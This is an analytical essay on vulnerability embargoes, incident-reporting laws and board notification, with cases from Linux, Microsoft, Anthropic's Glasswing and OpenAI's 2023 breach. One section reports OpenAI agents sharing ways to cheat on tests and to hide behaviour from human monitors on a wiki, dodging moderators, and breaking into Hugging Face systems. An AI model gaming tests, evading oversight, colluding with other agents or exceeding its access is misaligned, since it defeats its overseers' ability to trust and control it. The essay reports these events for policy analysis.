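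Anyone who learns of a serious flaw in a listed company's product may hold information that would move its share price, so each person told is another who could trade on it. This is a reason to attach a trading ban to the briefing, but a poor reason to leave out directors. No sensible embargo could have excluded the person whose sale caused the trouble, and directors who knew about the flaws could have told him to wait.

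### Copy Fail: a warning that nobody had to give

In the Linux cases of 2026, even organisations that met all the criteria for early notice did not get it. Copy Fail was a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The security company Theori found the flaw with an AI tool called Xint and told the kernel's security team on 23 March, according to CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop*. Theori published the flaw with a working exploit in late April, and by 1 May CISA had added Copy Fail to its catalogue of flaws under active attack.

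Accounts differ on how ready the distributions were. CyberScoop reports that the major ones had already issued patches, while Techzine's *Linux distributions worldwide targeted by the Copy Fail exploit* says Theori published before a fix was ready. Both accounts may be partly right, as messages on Openwall's public list suggest that the kernel developers had released a fix but nobody had told the distributions how urgent it was.

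The only signal the kernel team gave was a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, published on 25 April. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, wondered why people had ignored it. Solar Designer found that the team had given 168 kernel flaws scores between 7.1 and 9.8 that day, so this one did not stand out. A board that receives a long list of flaws marked "high" may likewise be no better informed than one that receives nothing.

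Theori had given the kernel team much better information than a score. *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* (James, 2026) quotes Brian Pak of Xint as saying that the company supplied a fully working exploit with its report and only later learned that such details don't automatically go downstream. James, a Gentoo developer, asked, "Is the kernel honestly proud of how this went?" He also found a public message from 27 March that described the kind of exposure involved.

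Kroah-Hartman replied that the process had worked as designed. Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail* that the security team's job is to get a flaw fixed in the main version of Linux as fast as possible, after which its role ends, and that it makes no announcements to anyone. Solar Designer had asked whether the team could warn distributions directly, about a week ahead, of the few flaws likely to become high-profile. Greg KH (2026) refused in *CVE-2026-31431*, writing that "we are NOT allowed to notify anyone about anything" ahead of time. He said that if the team told some people early, it would have to tell everyone, and that legal and government agencies had agreed to let it operate only on that basis.

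Theori could have warned the distributions itself, but Openwall's rules require a researcher who finds a kernel flaw to tell the kernel team first, wait for the fix, and only then approach the private list. In a message on the public list, Openwall (2026) acknowledges that its rules and the kernel's own make it difficult and somewhat discouraging for researchers to warn distributions, although Copy Fail was severe enough to justify special handling. The kernel team knew the danger but had a policy of silence, and neither it nor the researchers had a duty to make sure that the distributions heard.

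### Dirty Frag: an embargo on a flaw whose fix was public

Copy Fail prompted the researcher Hyunwoo Kim to look for similar flaws. He found two, which he named Dirty Frag, that together let an ordinary user take control of a machine. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag* (2026), he reported them to the kernel maintainers on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the kernel's networking mailing list. A fix for one of the two entered the public code on 5 May. On 7 May, at 15:01 UTC, Kim reported the flaws to the distributions' private mailing list and asked for a five-day embargo.

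The embargo lasted four hours. Someone unconnected with Kim published an exploit for one of the flaws that day, so he consulted the distributions' maintainers and released his own account at 18:59 UTC. In a message quoted by The Record, Kim wrote that there was no patch at that point. This was true in practice for the distributions' users, because the code change of 5 May had not yet reached them.

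The Decoder attributed the failure to third parties who had independently discovered the same class of flaw. At least one of the exploits published that day had a different origin. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, its pseudonymous author, SiCk (2026), wrote that he built it from the public fix after another security specialist publicly remarked that the fix looked related to Copy Fail. He said he had no contact with anyone on the private list and didn't know about the planned date. He also apologised to Kim, which suggests he thought his release had done the damage. However, The Record reports that nobody knows who the third party was.

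James (2026), in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, welcomed the correction because several people had assumed a leak from inside the list. An organiser can respond to a leak by shortening the list or investigating the member responsible, and to rediscovery by shortening the embargo. Neither remedy helps much when the fix is public and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from it, as SiCk did.

The order of notification made this more likely. Openwall normally treats a flaw as public once its fix is in a public repository, but it makes an exception for kernel flaws because of how the kernel team works. Kim went to the maintainers first and to the distributions once a fix existed, as Openwall's rules require. Anyone watching the kernel's code could therefore see the fix two days before the distributions heard about the flaw, and a shorter private list would not have changed that.

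Distributions then rushed out patches. Microsoft observed limited attacks that might have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. The 5 May fix had also accidentally opened another flaw. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026) quotes the message in which Kim announced this and estimated that the flaw had remained open for about nine days. A director who had read "fixed on 5 May" in a report would have wrongly concluded that the problem was over.

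As with Dirty Frag, the embargo on another kernel flaw ended early. A researcher reported the flaw to the private list on 14 May, with publication planned for 20 May, but the embargo lasted less than three and a half hours.

### When a member may have leaked

Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases patches, so that they can prepare defences for their customers. Attackers began exploiting flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on 7 July 2025, one day before the patches came out. Microsoft then examined whether a partner in the program had leaked the details.

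The timing was suspicious, but it didn't prove a leak. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in May, so other people knew where to look. Microsoft still stopped giving sample attack code in advance to some partners, including Chinese companies, which must by law report flaws to their government. By giving these partners less technical detail, Microsoft could reduce the harm from a possible leak without settling who was responsible or expelling every partner it doubted.

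### Project Glasswing

Anthropic faced the same choice as an AI developer. Its Mythos model was so good at finding security flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Instead, it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving about 50 organisations access for defensive work. They included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Cisco and the bank JPMorgan. Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, and could write a working exploit for such flaws on the first attempt more than 83% of the time.

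The first terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. According to Quartz, Anthropic said partners had pushed for this themselves because they feared exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets if attackers knew they were involved. The fear of becoming a target is a good reason to keep the membership secret, but a much weaker reason to keep a flaw from a regulator, who could receive the finding in confidence.

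In May Anthropic revised the terms. Partners may now reveal that they take part and share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. They must still follow responsible-disclosure norms, which means allowing time for patches and withholding details that would help an attacker. Anthropic said it had adapted the terms as the programme matured so that important information could be shared more widely.

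Some of the pressure came from Congress. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. He urged OpenAI and other competitors to take the same approach. Other critics argued that the restrictions put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Anthropic apparently began sending out the new terms the week before Gottheimer's letter, so the letter probably didn't cause the change.

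Financial regulators had been pressing privately for the same change because the programme excluded most of the bodies that supervise banks, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had already called bank chief executives to a meeting about the risks. Anthropic was preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, at the request of the governor of the Bank of England.

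A supervisor can't patch a bank's software, but it may be the only body able to see that several banks could fail at once because they depend on the same flawed product. It can see this only if each bank is free to report what it has found.

The new terms allow partners to share but don't make them do so, so a bank can still keep its weaknesses from its supervisor unless a law requires it to report them. The Next Web adds that the revision doesn't remove the basic imbalance, since 40 to 50 organisations still see what Mythos finds before everyone else.

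The US government has since set up its own clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, under Executive Order 14409. It takes in reports of software flaws found with AI, checks them, removes duplicates and helps decide which to fix first. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it. According to a law-firm summary published by Mondaq, Gold Eagle passes flaws on through CERT/CC's existing disclosure platform and does not replace ordinary disclosure or breach reporting.

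Participation is voluntary, and companies may hesitate because the 2015 law that shields them from liability for sharing information about threats was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The summary advised participants to look for contractual protection in case it lapsed. Through Gold Eagle, officials can at least learn of a flaw before the press does. But it covers software that AI examines, so a developer would not ordinarily use it to report a jailbreak of its own model.

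### Authorities that cannot write the patch

Openwall asks anyone posting to its private list to consider what reasonable action the recipients could take during the embargo. US-CERT, a bank supervisor or a hospital would seem to pass that test only if actions other than writing a patch count. In both Linux cases, administrators could protect their machines before a patch arrived by switching off the affected component. Infosecurity Magazine's report on Dirty Frag warns that this may break some secure network connections, so organisations had to work out what they could do without. With a few days' notice, an agency could prepare advice on switching off the component and identify who would struggle to follow it, without seeing the exploit.

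Directors of an AI developer can similarly fund a repair or hold back a product. They will also have to answer for the flaw if it causes harm, as Intel's chief executive had to answer to Congress for his company's embargo.

Kroah-Hartman's refusal rests on the strongest objection to telling authorities early. Linux runs almost everywhere, so a team that warned one government would find it hard to refuse the others. Some governments also collect undisclosed flaws for spying, so a vendor has reason to worry about what an agency would do with an early report. Neither concern applies much inside a company, because an AI developer has one board, and briefing it creates no obligation to brief any other company's board.

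Dirty Frag shows that secrecy can fail even when nobody on the list leaks, but that isn't a reason for a developer to add names freely. A company that runs its model on its own servers doesn't publish the code of each repair, so outsiders can't read the fix as SiCk did. More of the remaining risk then comes from the people who know, which strengthens the case for limited notice.

The harder problem is making sure that the notice goes out. Glasswing's partners are now free to warn regulators, but Theori was also free to warn the Linux distributions, and the warning did not reach them in time. A company rule that only allows managers to brief the board would leave the same gap. The rule has to set a fixed date and name the person who must do the briefing.

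## Laws that require a report before the fix

Glasswing's partners may warn a regulator about a flaw, but the terms don't require it. Some laws require companies to tell an authority by a set date, which can fall before a fix exists. European and American laws mostly apply only after somebody has exploited the flaw or an incident has done harm. Under a stricter rule in force since September 2021, makers of network products in China have two days to report a flaw to the industry ministry, even if nobody has exploited it.

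### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU, from routers to phone apps. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties in Article 14 took effect on 11 September 2026. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a manufacturer must report a flaw in its product once it becomes aware that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. A researcher exploiting a flaw in good faith, to test a product or get it fixed, doesn't trigger this duty. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents, such as an intruder inserting malicious code into the channel that delivers updates.

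For an exploited flaw, the manufacturer files up to three reports:

- An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, which tells the authorities that attackers are exploiting the flaw and, where known, in which member states the product is available.
- A notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, with general information about the product, the flaw and the exploit, any measures that users can take, and how sensitive the manufacturer considers the information.
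- A final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available, covering the flaw's severity and impact, the update, and whatever the manufacturer knows about the attacker.

Authorities therefore get most of the detail once users have some way to protect themselves. But a manufacturer that never produces a fix doesn't have to file a final report, because that deadline depends on the fix. The authorities can ask for progress reports in the meantime. For a severe incident, the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification, whether or not the problem has been fixed.

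The first two deadlines depend on when a company becomes "aware". Under the European Commission's guidance, as Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations* explains it, awareness begins when a prompt first assessment shows with sufficient certainty that someone is exploiting the flaw, even if the investigation isn't finished. If a customer reports at 4.30 on a Friday afternoon that several devices are running unknown processes and sending out data, a company that files on Monday may already be late. But the guidance doesn't require weekend staffing, and the 24 hours don't start if a message arrives outside business hours and nobody notices it. A company that watches its inbox less closely can therefore get more time.

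The manufacturer sends the report at the same time to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the computer security incident response team (CSIRT) of the country where the manufacturer mainly makes its security decisions. That CSIRT then forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is available, and gives national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the act, the information they need.

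The manufacturer must also tell affected users and, where necessary, explain how to protect themselves. According to Mondaq, the Commission accepts that this notice can omit technical detail that would help attackers. If the manufacturer doesn't inform users in time, the CSIRT may do it instead. In the Copy Fail case, by contrast, nobody had a duty to warn the Linux distributions when Theori and the kernel team did not.

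### When a CSIRT may hold a report back

A manufacturer can't postpone its own report because a fix is unfinished or because it has agreed to an embargo. Only the CSIRT that receives the report can delay passing it on, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) sets the conditions. The CSIRT must conclude that the risks of forwarding the report outweigh the benefits, and that handling restrictions such as the Traffic Light Protocol can't reduce those risks enough. At least one of these conditions must also hold:

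- The manufacturer expects to provide an effective mitigation within 72 hours. If it misses that date, the CSIRT must forward the report.
- The report contains enough information for someone to build an exploit, in which case the CSIRT can wait until an effective mitigation exists.
- The CSIRT can give its counterparts enough information to protect people without sending everything.
- The CSIRT is acting as a trusted intermediary in a coordinated disclosure, and the parties haven't yet agreed to release the information.

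A CSIRT may also withhold a report from a counterpart that has suffered a security incident or can't keep information confidential. If an incident casts doubt on the reporting platform, the CSIRT can stop sending reports through it.

ENISA normally sees everything immediately, even when other countries have to wait. In "particularly exceptional circumstances" the manufacturer can ask for an exception, for example because circulating the 72-hour notification would create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that the manufacturer has filed a report and raised security grounds, along with general information about the product and the general nature of the exploit. If ENISA believes there is a systemic risk, it must recommend that the CSIRT release the rest.

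This is close to limited notice. The recipient gets enough information to ask for more, and a named body must decide when to send it. A CSIRT that delays forwarding a report must immediately give ENISA its reason and say when it expects to forward the report. A company that withholds technical detail from its directors could adopt the same rule, so that someone has to justify the delay and give it an end date.

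### The 2023 letters and what lawmakers changed

The European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) would have required manufacturers to send ENISA details of an exploited flaw within 24 hours. ENISA would then have forwarded them to national CSIRTs unless it had security grounds not to.

Many security specialists objected. SC Media counted 56 signatories to an open letter of 3 October 2023, including Vint Cerf of Google and people from the security companies ESET and Rapid7. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023), they warned that dozens of government agencies would gain a real-time database of unfixed flaws, which agencies could use for spying and intruders could steal. They also expected researchers to report fewer flaws if each report set off a wave of notifications to governments.

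Another group of organisations made a similar case in *Open letter calling on EU lawmakers to not require sharing technical details*. ISPAB, a US federal advisory board on information security and privacy, supported the act's general aim but was concerned that early reporting to ENISA and member states would increase risk.

The signatories were right that the list of recipients is long. Most products are on sale throughout the EU, so a typical report can reach 28 bodies, the 27 national CSIRTs and ENISA. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, CERT/CC's formula gives a 2.8% chance that at least one does. At 1 in 100, the chance is about 25%. These odds are illustrative. The formula also treats leaks as independent, but a single break-in at a shared platform could expose many reports at once.

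As with a breach, though, at least one attacker already knows about every flaw that manufacturers must report. A leak could still do great harm, because anyone who can read the report could then exploit a flaw that only a few attackers had been using quietly. How much detail the report contains therefore matters more than whether governments receive one.

Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but reduced what the early report must contain, moving general information about the flaw and exploit to the 72-hour stage. They also accepted the request to exempt good-faith research. They did not accept the signatories' proposal that manufacturers report only flaws with a mitigation, within 72 hours of that mitigation becoming public. The signatories also wanted an explicit ban on agencies using the reports for intelligence or offensive purposes, but the reporting articles do not include one. The articles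 do require that information about flaws with no mitigation be shared only with those who need to know, though an intelligence service might claim that it needs to know.

The signatories also argued that a skilled person can reconstruct a flaw just from knowing that it exists. The Commission later accepted part of this argument. Its delegated regulation recognises that, in rare cases, a report could let even someone with limited skills build an exploit, for instance when the vulnerable version differs only slightly from a safe one. The remedy is to delay forwarding the report to other countries, which doesn't help if the report leaks from the CSIRT that received it.

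### The first months of reporting

ENISA's reporting platform opened on 11 September 2026 (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Shortly before the launch, ComplexDiscovery described several gaps. Companies had to fill in a web form by hand because their own systems couldn't file automatically, and ENISA told them to wait if the platform was down. The platform's 72-hour counter could also show a report as overdue less than 72 hours after the company became aware of the flaw.

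The act allows anyone to report an unexploited flaw voluntarily and requires the authorities to keep the information confidential. Voluntary reporting was the easiest legal route for a company that wanted to warn authorities before an attack, but ComplexDiscovery noted that the platform didn't accept voluntary reports at launch.

The fines may also start later than the reporting duties. Mondaq gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 2.5% of global annual revenue. ComplexDiscovery points out that the article on penalties isn't among the provisions that took effect early, so the text appears to allow these fines only from 11 December 2027. If that reading is right, companies have fifteen months to practise reporting before they face the act's main sanction.

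Evidence on whether early reporting works will be slow to arrive. ENISA must send a group of national officials a technical report on trends every two years, and the first is due by September 2028. Commentary in autumn 2026 covered deadlines and forms but gave no count of the flaws reported and no evidence on whether the warnings helped anyone.

### Reporting the fact of a breach without the method

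The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a company to tell investors about a serious breach even while it is still repairing the damage. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form on which listed companies announce major events, took effect in December 2023. It covers material cybersecurity incidents, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effects on the business.

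A public company has four business days to disclose a material cybersecurity incident under SEC rules, counted from when it decides that the incident is material, not from when it discovers it. This gives management some control over the start date. The SEC limits that control by requiring the decision "without unreasonable delay". When it adopted the rule in 2023, it gave the example of a company deliberately postponing a meeting of the board committee responsible for the decision, which would be an unreasonable delay.

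The form's instructions let the company leave out technical information about its response, its systems or potential vulnerabilities if the detail would impede the response or the repair. An unfinished repair therefore doesn't excuse a company from reporting the breach, though it can justify withholding how the intruder got in. An unexploited flaw doesn't trigger a filing, because an incident requires an unauthorised event on the company's systems.

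A company can delay the whole announcement only if the US Attorney General decides that announcing would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing. The delay can last up to 30 days, with one extension of up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances involving national security, the Attorney General can add a final period of up to 60 days. Any longer delay needs an SEC order.

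AT&T, the US phone company, received such a delay. According to its filing of 12 July 2024, it learned on 19 April that an intruder claimed to have copied its call records, and the Justice Department approved delays on 9 May and 5 June. AT&T announced the breach twelve weeks after learning of the claim. It gave the dates and the kinds of records taken, and said the intruder had entered a workspace on another company's cloud platform, but did not explain how.

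The rule covers only companies that file reports with the SEC, so it leaves out a privately held AI developer unless it has public reporting duties for another reason. The rule also serves investors, so a jailbreak that endangers the public but barely affects the company's finances may not count as material.

### Incident rules for AI developers

The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar gap for AI. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, the Act generally does not cover standalone cloud services unless they support a product's main function. A chatbot that people use through a website may be exempt, while a phone app that depends on the same model may be covered. Even for the app, it is unclear whether a jailbreak that makes the model answer a forbidden question counts as an exploited flaw.

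Lawmakers have written separate incident rules for developers of the most capable models.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or from losing control of a model; harm from a "catastrophic risk"; in some cases, a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority such as the police |
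| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, which the amended act describes in terms close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

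The code of practice is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 55 of the act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days.

California's SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If thieves copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would generally owe California no report, because the theft counts only if it results in death or injury. Under the EU code, the developer could have to report the same theft within five days.

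California and the EU both limit disclosure of the reports. The California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. The state can share them with the governor, legislators and the federal government, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains, but SB 53 requires officials to weigh the risks to the developer's cybersecurity and trade secrets before sharing them. In the EU, the AI Act's confidentiality rules bind the officials who receive reports.

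None of these rules requires a developer to report an unexploited flaw simply because it is serious. If an outside tester finds a universal jailbreak and nobody uses it to cause harm, the developer does not have to tell an authority, whether or not it fixes the flaw.

Another California duty comes closest to requiring an earlier warning. Large developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summary could mention a security weakness that makes such a risk worse. But developers summarize their own assessments, and could describe the overall risk accurately without identifying the weakness or how long the repair has taken.

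### Would US law have covered OpenAI's agent incidents?

In 2026 OpenAI's agents used a German programming wiki as a message board to share ways of cheating on tests. In July other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, said the transparency laws passed in the US so far "wouldn't actually cover these events" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*).

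Johnston appears to be right about most of SB 53's triggers. Neither incident is known to have caused death or injury, or damage close to $1 billion. New York's law was not yet in force. The SEC's rule covers incidents on or through a company's own systems that matter to its investors, and it didn't apply to OpenAI, which had no public reporting duty.

But SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of triggers omits this one, so anyone relying on that summary would reach Johnston's conclusion too easily.

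The agents on the wiki shared tips for hiding their behaviour from human monitors, according to Nolan. If they used those tips on OpenAI's monitoring, that could count as deception against OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages, an agent posted a workaround for the others, but it was directed at the moderators, not OpenAI. OpenAI was testing the agents, but that doesn't settle the matter, because a test of whether an agent can complete a task isn't necessarily designed to provoke deception.

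The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Cheating on tests through a wiki probably doesn't meet it. The break-in at Hugging Face is a closer case because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But one intrusion doesn't necessarily show a greater risk of harm on the scale the law requires. Johnston's claim is therefore probably correct for the wiki and debatable for Hugging Face.

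OpenAI would initially make that judgement itself. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but would first have to learn about an incident that the company had decided not to report. Johnston wanted the public to be informed, but a report would have gone confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, whose annual public summaries, due to begin in 2027, will contain only anonymised information.

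The EU's rules may have worked better. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it wouldn't say when. Nolan says Article 55 sets deadlines of 15 days, and two days for the most severe incidents, but these come from the code of practice. If the wiki incident counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline was five days from when OpenAI learned of its model's involvement. Without the filing date, outsiders can't tell whether the company met any deadline or reported only once journalists were asking questions.

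### What the laws require directors to know

Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act puts the duty to report on "the manufacturer" and doesn't mention its board. In *The Cyber Resilience Act clock doesn't stop for weekends* (Help Net Security, 2026), Aurimas Bakas argues that boards are focusing on the wrong part of the act. Bakas is chief executive of Copla, a company with an interest in selling compliance. He says boards concentrate on CE marking, the label showing that a product meets EU rules, because it is easy to picture and has a well-known deadline in December 2027. He wants directors to ask whether the company could file an early warning within 24 hours, and who would file it.

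That is a good test of preparation, but it doesn't ensure that directors hear about an actual flaw. The SEC comes a little closer by requiring listed companies to explain in their annual reports how their boards oversee cybersecurity risks and learn about them. But a company could satisfy the rule by describing quarterly briefings, which could leave directors unaware of a serious breach for nearly three months.

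The EU code goes further and asks developers to assign oversight of serious risks to a board committee or a suitable independent body, but it sets no deadline for telling that body about each incident. SB 53 requires large developers to share employees' whistleblowing reports with directors every quarter, which helps only when an employee has made one. A company could therefore warn ENISA within 24 hours and not tell its directors until months later.

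Notifying outside officials before the company's own directors would be hard to defend on security grounds. The early warning contains almost no technical detail, and the company has already accepted that dozens of officials in other organisations may see it. Sending eight directors the same text would add little risk. The CSIRTs that get the earliest notice usually can't write the patch, so directors' inability to write it isn't a reason to tell them later.

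The simplest remedy is to require anyone who files a report with an authority to send a copy to the board, or a named board committee, at the same time. Technical detail could follow later, on the same need-to-know terms that the authorities use.

A rule tied to these laws would miss any flaw they don't cover, including most jailbreaks. The company would still need its own deadline for telling directors about those flaws, counted from when staff confirm the flaw. If it waited for proof of an attack, directors would find out too late to prevent one.

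## OpenAI's 2023 breach: the board was told, the public was not

When a hacker broke into OpenAI in early 2023, no AI incident law was in force, so the company could largely decide whom to tell. The hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, relying on two unnamed people familiar with the incident. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the report as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

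OpenAI executives told the staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They thought the intruder was a private person and knew of no link to another country's government, so they saw no threat to national security.

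OpenAI's reason for not telling the public is defensible, since no customer needed to change a password or watch a bank account. Its reason for not telling the FBI is much weaker. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, but the FBI was better placed to check that, and a private individual can still sell what he steals. Secrecy also could not protect an unfinished repair very well once the whole staff knew about the breach, although the news did stay out of the press for nearly fifteen months.

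Some employees worried that China or another foreign adversary could steal the company's technology in the same way, and others questioned how seriously OpenAI took security. The immediate loss may have been small. In mid-2024 Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times that even the theft of her company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful to society. The employees worried mainly about the future, when the same defences would protect more dangerous technology.

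### The memo to directors

Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems far smarter than people, in 2023. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he sent it to a few colleagues and a couple of senior leaders, most of whom told him it was helpful.

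A few weeks later, he said, there was a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that management was very unhappy about this. "Apparently, the board hassled leadership about security," he told Patel. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said someone there also told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He admitted he could have been more diplomatic.

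OpenAI disputes Aschenbrenner's description of its security. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that this applied particularly to the 2023 breach, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company". The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a shorter reprint of the Times report, omits both her remark and the earlier briefing of the board. Someone who read only the reprint could easily conclude that directors first heard about the problem from Aschenbrenner.

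The dates conflict. The Times says Aschenbrenner wrote to the board after the 2023 breach, but if OpenAI told its board about that breach before he joined, the breach can't have happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo. He may have meant a different incident or misremembered the order of events. A correction in Patel's transcript says that an item once linked at that point was not the incident he meant, but it doesn't identify the right one. If there was a second incident, the Times report doesn't show whether management told the board about it.

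### The dismissal and the shared document

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* cited one person with knowledge of the matter and said it wasn't clear what information he had leaked. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) described the allegation as leaking to journalists, but Aschenbrenner says OpenAI objected to a document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment.

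The document was a brainstorming paper on the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Aschenbrenner said employees shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and a link to internal slides didn't work for outsiders. When he asked what was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public because the company had announced a four-year plan for the superalignment team.

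According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI also said he had been unforthcoming when investigators asked who had received the document, and it objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders. He said the company told him the security memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than giving him another warning. Bourgeois said the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation".

Both sides therefore agree that OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of leaking, but they disagree about whether the memo made his punishment worse. OpenAI's statement to the Times denies that it did, but doesn't address whether he was warned for writing to directors. The statement also came late. OpenAI did not reply to Transformer in June for its article *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, had seen no denial more than a week after the interview.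 He found the story damning but noted that it was only Aschenbrenner's side.

Aschenbrenner's dismissal may have had other causes. He was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. He had also declined to sign the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) quotes former colleagues who found him abrasive, including one who was alarmed by how readily he annoyed senior people. Without the written warning or OpenAI's record of the dismissal, outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered.

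The warning matters even if OpenAI is right about the dismissal. Patel found it odd to treat the board as an outsider when its job is to check whether the company is fulfilling its mission, though he suggested that a defender of the company could say Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command. A company could reasonably discipline someone for circulating technical detail too widely. But Aschenbrenner had already sent the memo to colleagues, and by his account the warning was for sending it to directors.

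### Was telling the board enough?

The board could make management spend more on security, but it had no means of tracing the hacker, finding out whether other AI companies had suffered similar intrusions, or judging what the theft meant for US policy. GZERO Media pointed out that the United States was using export controls to keep advanced AI technology from China, and that Washington would have to change its approach if China could steal what it needed from poorly protected companies. Officials can't take thefts into account when setting policy if they don't know about them.

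Telling the board was a reasonable substitute for telling the public, but not for telling the FBI, which OpenAI could have done confidentially. The strongest counterargument is that the stolen material was probably not very dangerous in 2023, but OpenAI's directors and executives were poorly placed to make that judgement for the government.

Telling the board also helps less if the directors later leave. Most of the directors from April 2023 had left by the end of the year, after the fight over Altman. Unless someone gave the new directors a written account of the breach, they would not have known to ask whether the repairs were finished.

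### What directors could do with management's account

In April 2023 the board heard about the breach from the executives responsible for the security that had failed. The same executives had judged what the hacker took and who he was likely to be, and had decided whether to tell the police. Directors could question these conclusions, but the same people would answer. To check the answers independently, directors would have needed to question the security engineers without executives present or hire an outside firm to examine the access logs.

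Aschenbrenner's memo gave directors a source other than management. OpenAI says the board already knew about the 2023 breach when he joined. If he is right that directors pressed management after reading the memo, an employee's criticism prompted questions that management's own report may not have. The evidence is thin, because he knew of the board's reaction only at second hand and nobody has described what directors asked in April.

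The memo was not a neutral check either, because Aschenbrenner had strong views about China and might have overstated the weaknesses. Directors would still have needed someone with access to the systems to test his claims, but they could only arrange that if the memo reached them. An employee who expects a warning for writing to the board will probably not write, which again leaves directors with only management's account.

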